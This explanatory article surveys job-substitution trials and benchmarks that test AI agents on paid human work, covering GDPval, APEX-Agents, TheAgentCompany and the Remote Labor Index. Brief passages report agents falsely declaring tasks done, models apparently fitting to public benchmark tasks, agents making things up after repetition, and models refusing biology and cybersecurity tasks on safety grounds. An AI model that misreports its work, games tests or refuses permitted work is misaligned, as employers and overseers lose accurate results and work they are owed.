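# Job-substitution trials: testing AI agents by giving them human jobs

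## What a job-substitution trial is

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the results of a trial in which six AI models attempted eleven tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and it had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026 Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models had attempted Epoch's work, and that again none had met the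 employee standard.

A job-substitution trial evaluates an AI agent by giving it work that an employer or client pays a person to do. Judges apply the same standard to the agent as they would to that person. An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps using tools such as a browser, files, email or a payment account, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

A trial on real work may catch failures that a professional exam would miss. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis warns that human tests were designed to tell people apart, and that their scores can mislead when the candidate is a machine. An accountancy exam does not test whether candidates can find a missing invoice or notice that a client has sent last year's file, because nearly every human candidate can. An AI model may pass the exam and still fail at these tasks.

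### Tasks, roles, occupations and employment

The word "job" can mean several things. A task is one piece of work with a definable result, such as a chart or a reconciled account. A role is the ongoing set of tasks, relationships and responsibilities that one worker holds. An occupation is the category statisticians use to group people with similar roles, and employment is the number of people firms pay to work in that occupation.

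Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Their standard tool is O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* applies the same approach to AI research. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The approach is sensible within limits, but it can lead people to treat a job as nothing more than the sum of its tasks.

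In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand three of his own tasks to AI. He gave even odds that AI would manage the last of the three by about early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then, because the bottleneck would move to another part of the work. For example, Epoch's staff prepare podcast interviews by thinking up questions in advance. If an AI writes better questions, the hard part becomes the recording, where somebody has to understand the answer and ask what a curious listener would ask next. Such bottlenecks are hard to list beforehand because people often discover them only after the earlier ones have gone.

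People also learn a role over time. After six months, they know which supplier is always late and what the boss dislikes. A set of separate tasks doesn't test whether an agent could learn such things. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. This is weak evidence about office work, but most roles require the ability to learn from experience.

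An agent that fills one role at one firm might still be unable to fill the whole occupation, because the same title can mean different work elsewhere, with other software, customers and legal duties. Even when technology takes over much of an occupation's work, that does not by itself determine what happens to employment. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Forty years ago, both did largely routine work that software can take over. Accounting clerks' employment fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, as the occupation became more specialised. Inventory clerks had looked just as exposed but followed a different pattern. Even a forecaster in the 1980s who knew exactly which tasks computers would master could have been badly wrong about one of the two occupations.

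### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader in AI, proposed judging machines by the jobs they can do. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", published in *AI Magazine*, he suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, with what he called the employment test. An AI passes if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward that goal "by the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", in a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*.

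Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, a catalogue with more than 1,500 entries. His sample of 22, which he also showed in a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, ranges from paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer to dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what else they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

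Taken literally, the measure is the number of kinds of job that machines do acceptably, divided by the number of kinds on the list. It gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, although shops employ far more people, and it doesn't account for cost. Nilsson also didn't strictly separate tasks from jobs. His test counts jobs, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the abstract of his article, which refers to automating most of the *tasks* that humans perform for pay. In the abstract, Nilsson also made it a condition that the systems be general-purpose, so that people could teach them any of thousands of jobs. Building a separate machine for each job on the list would have raised the ratio without meeting his goal.

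Adams and colleagues adopted his proposal as a pragmatic goal for research on general AI, reasoning that human intelligence is too varied for any fine-grained measure. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* later framed the question as whether an AI can "hold down a job", which is a somewhat higher bar than doing the job once.

The current term is "drop-in remote worker". Leopold Aschenbrenner used it in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, which predicted that chatbots would develop into agents resembling "drop-in remote worker replacements". Such an AI would join a company as a remote employee would, with a login, a manager and a place in the chat channels. This is narrower than Nilsson's test because it excludes all manual work, and at least eight of his 22 sample jobs are manual. It is also stricter in one way. Nilsson required only that machines do the job acceptably,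 so an employer could have rebuilt the workplace around them, while a drop-in worker has to take over a person's job without such changes.

Requiring an agent to be a drop-in replacement can also mislead. Firms design roles around people, and a firm may be able to get the same result another way. Self-checkout tills, for example, have taken over some of cashiers' work, though a till would fail any trial as a cashier. An agent's failure as a drop-in replacement is therefore weaker evidence that a job is safe than it looks.

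### The choices that define a trial

The same model can look competent or hopeless depending on how a trial is designed. The designers have to decide whose work the agent takes on, whether the setting is real or simulated, and whether the agent gets a single assignment or an ongoing job. They also decide what context and accounts it receives, what help it can have, who judges its work, what human baseline it is compared with, and what counts as success.

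The choice of work alone has a large effect on the result. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, used 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had already completed to the clients' satisfaction, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Work sold as single jobs has a written brief and a clear end, which favours the agent. Ho, at Epoch, instead picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI.

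Simulated settings can be elaborate. The APEX-Agents benchmark imitates the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that its environments contain many files and applications irrelevant to the task, as a real computer would. Other trials use real businesses. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Unlike a simulation, a trial in a real shop can lose money and can't be repeated under the same conditions, but it exposes the agent to things suppliers do that no designer thought of.

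Assignments also differ in length. Researchers measure how long a task a model can handle by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though the model may need only minutes. In February 2026 Epoch AI cited horizons from the evaluation group METR of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, both since superseded. Epoch AI also cited a finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If it is 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. An employer therefore can't learn much from a single horizon about a role that mixes coding with clicking through web forms.

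An agent in a continuing job has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, which a long task does not by itself require. If it orders the wrong stock in week one, that stock is still on the shelf in week three.

In many offices, most of the work is finding out what the brief should be, so giving an agent the brief at the start can mean doing part of the job for it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observed that, in an earlier comparison with professionals, models did best when somebody had laid out the brief, the data and the formatting rules for them.

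The agent also needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. Elicitation is the work of adjusting the scaffold, budget and instructions to get a model's best performance. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes per task and said he could have done much more, but he wanted to reflect how he really used AI. His approach is a fair test of ordinary use but not of the models' best performance. Scaffolds also complicate comparisons over time. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported higher scores for newer models, those models also had stronger scaffolding, so the gains can't be attributed to the models alone.

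An intervention is any human help, correction or rescue during a trial. Epoch allowed none in October 2026. In an earlier attempt, Ho gave Claude around forty comments over two rounds of feedback on a draft article, and still concluded that he would rather rewrite it from scratch. If he had fixed the draft himself and published it, someone might have carelessly recorded the article as written by AI.

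The judge may be a computer program, an outside expert, a client or somebody who does the work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs, on over 3,000 text-based tasks. Judges need a human baseline to compare with, which is the measured performance of people on the same work under stated conditions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of freelance projects of the same name. Its baseline is the work that a paid professional delivered, and its automation rate is the share of projects where judges find the AI's work at least as good. One professional's work is a small baseline, though, because unless a second professional also does the project, nobody knows how often a competent human would fall short of the first.

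Many trials score work with a rubric, a list of requirements that the judge ticks off. Rubric scores are easy to misread because an agent can score highly while rarely getting a whole piece of work right. Suppose a piece of work has 20 essential requirements and an agent meets each with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. Its average rubric score is 90%, but the chance that it meets all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Real errors cluster, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the gap also appears in practice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week office projects, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score of any model tested but met all the criteria on just 3% of tasks.

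Success can mean several things. Mertens and colleagues set a low bar, requiring only output that is minimally sufficient without edits. The Remote Labor Index requires work equal in quality to a person's. An employer may care more about cost, and a shop owner about profit. An agent can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, it may produce acceptable work at ten times a person's price, or be a mediocre manager of a shop that makes money because it is on a good street.

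### Three claims a trial may support

The most direct claim is that the agent works unaided. To support it, a trial must either forbid human interventions or count every one, and it must report how often the result met the standard.

A different claim is that the agent works under supervision at lower total cost. Here an agent that often fails may still be worth having. Let *h* be the cost of a person doing the task, *c* the cost of running the agent, *r* the cost of checking its output, and *p* the probability that the output is good enough. If the person redoes every failed piece from scratch, the expected cost with the agent is c + r + (1 − p)h. This is less than h whenever

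c + r < p × h.

If a task costs $200 to do by hand, and the agent costs $5 to run and $40 to check, the agent saves money when it succeeds more than 22.5% of the time. If proper checking costs $150, because the reviewer has to trace every figure back to its source, the threshold rises to 77.5%. This calculation leaves out the value of a partly usable draft, which would lower the threshold, and the damage from errors the reviewer misses, which would raise it. Even so, checking costs affect the result so much that a trial that omits reviewing time cannot show that an agent saves money, however good the output looks.

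The claim that a team needs fewer people is harder to establish than either. The hours a team needs are the hours per piece of work multiplied by the number of pieces. If AI cuts the hours per piece by 30% and cheaper work brings in 43% more orders, the team still needs the same number of people. People may also spend the time they save on work that previously went undone. Only evidence about whole teams can show whether a team needs fewer people, ideally through a comparison with similar teams that did not get the AI. A score on separate tasks does not provide that evidence.

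The table sets out the main kinds of evidence and the claim that each can best support.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | Claim it can best support |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmarks | Models do a fixed set of separate tasks, with prepared briefs and a scoring rule | Unaided work on similar tasks |
| Real freelance projects | Agents redo projects that clients bought from professionals | Unaided work to a client's standard |
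| Trials on an organisation's own work | Staff give agents their tasks and judge the results | Unaided work; supervised work if staff record their time |
| A continuing post or business | An agent runs a shop, for example, over weeks or months | Unaided work in a role, if the trial counts interventions |
| Randomised comparisons | Researchers assign work at random to people, AI or both | Supervised work at lower cost |
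| Company reports | Firms describe staffing and service after replacing people with AI | A smaller team, usually with no comparison group |

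## What task benchmarks measure and what a job adds

Task benchmarks are the easiest trials to repeat, because researchers can give every new model the same briefs and score the results the same way. Since late 2024, several groups have built benchmarks from office work instead of exam questions. Scores have risen so quickly that most figures from the start of 2026 are already out of date. The scores measure how well an agent does the tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could do the jobs the tasks come from, partly because of what the designers leave out and partly because of how tasks combine into a job.

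### An imaginary software firm

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in a fictional software company, including programming, project management, personnel and finance. The agent has a browser, a code editor and access to the firm's code, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. Another AI model plays the agent's colleagues and answers its messages. Each task has checkpoints, most of which a program can verify, and the agent completes the task only if it passes all of them.

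In December 2024 the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues later got 30% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about $4 a task. Those models are now several generations old, and the failures remain more useful than the scores. One agent asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

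Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work, although most people would find the office work easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that training explains this, since AI developers concentrate on coding and can train models on plenty of public code, while firms keep their paperwork private.

Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to test people on the same tasks, so it is unclear how often a new employee would pass every checkpoint. They also based the tasks largely on their own idea of what such firms do. They caution against using the results to judge whether any particular job is at risk of full automation.

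### Comparing agents with experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. For these 44 occupations, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports and some images.

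The human baseline is the professional's own finished product. Other professionals in the same occupation compare it with the model's work, with both unlabeled, and choose the better one or call a tie. The blinding is imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

In the first round of GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score, perhaps because models have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

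However, the public scores may overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, has an extended version of GDPval whose tasks it keeps private. Five models that scored between 79% and 86% on the public tasks scored between 58% and 65% on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 lost 13 points and went from the lowest of the five scores to the highest, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27 points. If Mercor's tasks were just harder, they would probably have lowered every model's score by a similar amount. It seems more likely that some models had adapted to the public tasks, or to tasks very like them.

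Work can also lose a comparison and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had another group of experts rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, for failures such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. An employer might reasonably care more about those catastrophic failures than about the win rate.

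### Harder and messier tasks

Mercor also built APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, introduced in January 2026 (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes the tasks as set in 33 simulated worlds of shared files, with most requiring a written answer. An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric, and the agent passes only if the answer meets every criterion.

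The highest initial score was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% by February, and Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest leaderboard, in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, so the first and latest scores may not come from the same tasks, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

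The overall figure also doesn't show differences between the professions. In an earlier set of results, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reported that the best model scored 67.3% on consulting but only 55.7% on investment banking.

For the September revision, Mercor (2026) made agents find some of the facts they needed in messy communications. The same model sometimes searched the messages and sorted out the confusion in one run, then didn't look at them in the next. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, passed all four attempts on 56.3% of tasks. An employer who needs the same report every month would care more about that number than about the average.

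*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has longer tasks and covers more occupations. It turns projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks, into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. Only 150 of the tasks are public, so that developers can't train models on the rest. Scripts do most of the scoring by comparing the agent's files with the expert's.

In June 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* later reported 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has the newest results, reports 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but it uses a revised set of 122 tasks, so the 38.2% is the fairer comparison with the June result.

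The reported score also depends on which measure a company quotes. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. That is the model's partial-credit score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where it fully passed 34.2% of the tasks.

Scoring by script limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that no script could check, giving "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example. They preferred a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. That is sensible for a benchmark, but employers mostly pay game designers to create new games.

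### How much the bar and the choice of tasks matter

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues used a lower standard. Workers scored the AI's output on a nine-point scale, on which 7 meant usable without edits. According to Fortune, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, but their chance of reaching 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%. Two managers with different standards could disagree about whether to use the same output.

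Those models are now a year old. Mertens and colleagues estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year and projected that they would reach 80% to 95% at the minimum standard by 2029. Success rates were lower for legal and IT work than for the written tasks of construction and maintenance workers, but the study left out the work that those workers spend most of their day on.

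The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the bar. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported results on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model in late November, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%. The researchers argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose fields by share of GDP or occupational category, and that benchmarks should concentrate on work where frontier AI would be most valuable. Tasks chosen that way separate the top models well but are a poor sample of people's daily work. Some of the low scores also come from models refusing biology and cybersecurity tasks on safety grounds.

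Surge AI's *DAYJOB* results for tax work are lower still. Agents have to investigate a client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked, and they pass only if they meet 95% of the rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Someone describing how well AI did professional work in late 2026 could therefore accurately cite 82%, 46%, 19% or 11%.

Averaging across benchmarks wouldn't solve this, because they don't cover the economy evenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks to all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They found that agent development centres on programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work.

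### What the briefs leave out

In February 2026 Epoch AI compared GDPval and APEX-Agents with the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. All three give the agent one fixed brief. The agent works alone and hands in a result, and it cannot ask what the client meant or respond to comments. GDPval also supplies only the relevant files, so the agent never has to work out which of a firm's documents it needs. APEX-Agents is more realistic in this respect because its environments include irrelevant files. But none of the three includes the wider business context that an employee has to keep in mind, such as a firm's policies and strategy.

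GDPval discloses that it leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or communication between people. For many office workers, that would be most of the week. Graders judged 89% of the tasks to be well specified, which is good for a benchmark but fairly rare in the requests managers email to their staff.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much the detail in the prompts helped. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled most to work out the context. It is unsurprising that less guidance led to worse results, but the test covered only one model, from 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

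Each task ends when the agent hands it in, a limitation that longer briefs can't fix. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) criticizes both GDPval and TheAgentCompany for never requiring an agent to keep track of hundreds of connected sub-tasks or use what it learned last month. Some newer benchmarks try to add these demands. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes ClawMark, a benchmark in which the files and services an agent relies on change between working days.

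Epoch AI expected models that score higher on the three benchmarks to be more useful at work, mainly by helping people with individual tasks and much less by taking over whole jobs. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch's October trial on its own staff's work fits this prediction, since much newer models still produced nothing it would have accepted without revision.

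### Errors that compound

Even if a benchmark covered every task in a job, nobody could infer an agent's performance in the job from its average score. Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, each dependent on the one before. The chances multiply, as they did for the rubric with 20 requirements, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the work correctly only 36% of the time. With 98% accuracy per step, that rises to 67%.

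Small gains in per-step reliability therefore greatly increase success on long tasks. If a typical APEX-Agents task had 20 such steps, raising the pass rate from 24% to 82.4% would require raising per-step reliability from about 93% to 99%. Somebody watching the agent do single steps might barely notice the difference. This compounding may also explain why win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer.

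The simple calculation is far too pessimistic for an agent that can recover from its errors, because it treats every mistake as final. People at work often notice mistakes and fix them. Suppose the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and also catches and repairs 80% of its errors. Its effective reliability per step is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82%.

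An agent can recover from an error that leaves a visible sign and can still be undone. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, and a mistake in a balance sheet can leave totals that don't match. A misread brief leaves no such sign, because the work based on it can be consistent and neatly formatted. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, and found that roughly three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach to it. Checking each later step more carefully would have done little to prevent those failures.

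Errors aren't independent either. If GPT-6 Astra had had the same chance of success on every APEX-Agents task, it would have needed an 87% success rate on single attempts to pass 56.3% of them four times out of four. Even the best model on Mercor's newest leaderboard is below that. Presumably Astra nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. An employer who can tell in advance which tasks it passes reliably can safely delegate those.

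Agents may also become less reliable as they repeat a task. ACTION, a research institute led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that in early results from JobBench, a benchmark of tedious professional work, even the strongest models often skipped steps or made things up after many repetitions. The institute gives no figures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Jobs in which one weak task spoils the rest

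In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a product takes ten tasks, nine of them done perfectly and one at 20% quality. The average quality is 92%, which would be a high benchmark score, but the product keeps only 20% of its value.

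Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). They assume a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

Suppose a worker does three tasks, each at 80% quality, so the product has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its full value. An agent then takes over one task and does it at 70% quality. The worker now has 50% more time for each remaining task, and suppose this raises the quality of both to 90%. The product's value rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 57%. The firm gains from using the agent even though the agent does its task worse than the worker did. If the agent did all three tasks at 70% quality, the value would fall to 34%.

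Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the automatable tasks in a job will overstate how many workers lose out, at least where the tasks depend on each other in this way. Partial automation can even raise workers' pay, because the tasks they keep have become the bottleneck. But in the same model, a firm's best choice can jump from automating a little to automating a lot while the machines improve only gradually, so a long period in which AI merely assists people doesn't prove that this will continue.

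How far this applies depends on the job. The success rates of a surgeon's tasks probably do multiply, because one failed task can ruin the whole operation. A receptionist who forgets to order printer paper has still answered the phone, so an average score is a fairer guide for that kind of work.

Firms also group tasks into one job for reasons that a list of the tasks doesn't show. The person who negotiated a contract is the quickest one to ask when the supplier breaks it, because anybody else would have to read the file first. Somebody also has to be accountable for the result. If an agent takes over part of such a job, the firm has to decide who will handle the rest.

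Suppose an agent can do the work that takes up 70% of the hours in a role. A firm with ten people in that role could in principle give the remaining work to three of them, though those three would have to learn the background to their colleagues' cases. A firm with one person in the role would still need that person for the remaining 30%, and would have to agree part-time hours with them or find them other work. The same benchmark score could therefore mean seven job losses at the larger firm and none at the smaller one.

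### The cost of checking

Somebody also has to find out whether the agent's work is any good. The earlier formula for the cost of delegating applies to time as well. If a person needs *T* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check the agent's version, and redoes the failures, then with a success rate of *p* the expected time is

c + (1 − p)T.

This is less than *T* only when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

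Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and an agent succeeds at it 40% of the time. If checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, the expected time is 15 + 0.6 × 60, or 51 minutes, so the person saves nine minutes on average. If checking takes 30 minutes, the expected time with the same agent is 66 minutes, six more than doing the task without it.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected real figures for this calculation. On the public GDPval tasks, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The break-even success rate is therefore 109/404, or 27%. In the table, a speed above 1 means the professional finishes sooner with the model than without it, and success means graders preferred the model's work.

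| Model | Success rate | Speed with one attempt, then redoing failures | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o falls below the threshold, so using it wastes the professional's time, while o4-mini is just above it. Retrying increases both the time lost with a model below the threshold and the time saved with one above it, since each new attempt needs another check. The last column is based on the doubtful assumption that a model has the same chance of success on every attempt. A professional would rewrite the instructions after a failure, which should help, but the model would fail some tasks every time.

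The 109-minute review time is the least reliable number here. It comes from graders, who had nothing to lose if they missed an error, and a professional who has to sign the work might take longer. But experts thought much of GPT-5's losing work was usable, so a professional wouldn't always have to start again.

An agent that can't replace a worker may therefore save a good deal of labour. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with professionals, yet by this estimate a professional using it would have finished about a tenth sooner. If GPT-5.5's success rate is 84.9%, counting ties as successes, and checking still takes 109 minutes, the average time per task falls from 404 minutes to about 170, nearly two thirds of it spent checking. Even if the model never failed, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each task, unless the employer trusted the model enough to skip the check.

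## Real freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that people have already completed, most of them for paying clients. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Its 240 projects span 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000.

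The projects are long by the standards of AI benchmarks. The median took 11.5 hours, and the mean was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few took hundreds. Many also require several kinds of files that have to be consistent, such as a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures made from the model.

### Collecting the projects

Upwork sorts freelance work into 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues began by removing those that didn't suit a repeatable test. They left out physical work such as photography, jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, and anything that needs a team. They also left out search engine optimisation, because its results take months to appear, and desktop software, because judges couldn't view it in a web browser. They dropped content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information.

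The researchers then advertised on Upwork in each remaining category and bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, for an average of $41 a project. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs each. They supplied 550 projects, and the researchers kept those with a complete brief, files that judges could open and a finished product that a reasonable client would accept. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere, mostly from people whose work the researchers had found online.

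Leaving out content writing lowered the early scores. If the missing writing jobs made up a tenth of the market and agents could do 80% of them, including them would have raised a score of 2.5% to about 10%, but would raise a score of 41% only to about 45%. The omission therefore matters much less now than it did in 2025. The other omissions probably raise the scores, since agents would presumably struggle with jobs that involve clients and colleagues.

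The selection also guarantees that the human succeeds, because it excludes projects in which the freelancer misunderstood the client or delivered something unusable. An average freelancer who attempted all 240 projects would probably score below 100%.

### From brief to verdict

The agent receives the brief, the client's input files and a list of the file formats that judges can open. In the original trial, it was also told not to ask questions. It hands in a folder of finished files.

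Trained evaluators compare this folder with the professional's from the point of view of a reasonable client. They rate the AI's work 1 if the client would reject it, 2 if the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and 3 if it is also better overall. Up to three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3.

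Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that design work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They also told evaluators to be fair about small flaws, so the AI could leave out something minor if the professional had left it out too.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was likely because almost everything failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the grading was accurate. They re-examined every piece of AI work that had passed, and they found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50 projects. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of almost 6%, more than double the best score at the time.

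A judgment took 11.4 minutes on average. That was plenty of time to notice that a video stopped after eight seconds, but it is short for checking architectural drawings that somebody has to build from. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer as agents improve, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to spot.

### Redesigning an engagement ring

One client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of its emerald-cut one (a rectangle with trimmed corners). The agent gets a reference image and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

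The Center for AI Safety published the rings modelled by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 alongside the professional's. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models and might pass as professional work at a glance. But its prongs, the small claws that keep the stone from falling out, were crude rounded shapes. That might not have mattered to a client who only wanted a picture, but a jeweller has to make the ring from the 3D model.

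### How the first agents failed

Most of the failures in October 2025 were much more obvious. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators wrote for roughly 400 judgments into four groups. A piece of work could have more than one problem, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Work below professional standard, such as childlike drawings |
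| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts, or a video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty, damaged or unusable files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance from one view to the next |

A freelancer would have caught many of these problems by opening the files before sending them. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that required viewing a building from several angles or playing a game. Better tools and checking should fix empty files fairly easily, but they are less likely to turn a childlike drawing into a professional one.

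The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents separated vocals from the accompaniment in a music track, made sound effects for a retro video game and designed advertisements for a Halloween sale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with an interactive web visualisation, which requires only code.

### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

Manus did best in the first trial, succeeding on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 scored 1.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two projects (0.8%).

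Because the scores were so close to zero, the researchers also had evaluators compare pairs of AI attempts and choose the one nearer to what a client would accept. They converted the results into Elo ratings, with the professionals' rating fixed at 1,000. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, so agents were improving even on projects that all of them failed.

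The table below gives the main results since then. The number of successes is calculated from the percentage. The last column gives a 95% interval for sampling error, which shows how much the score might vary with a different set of 240 projects of the same kind.

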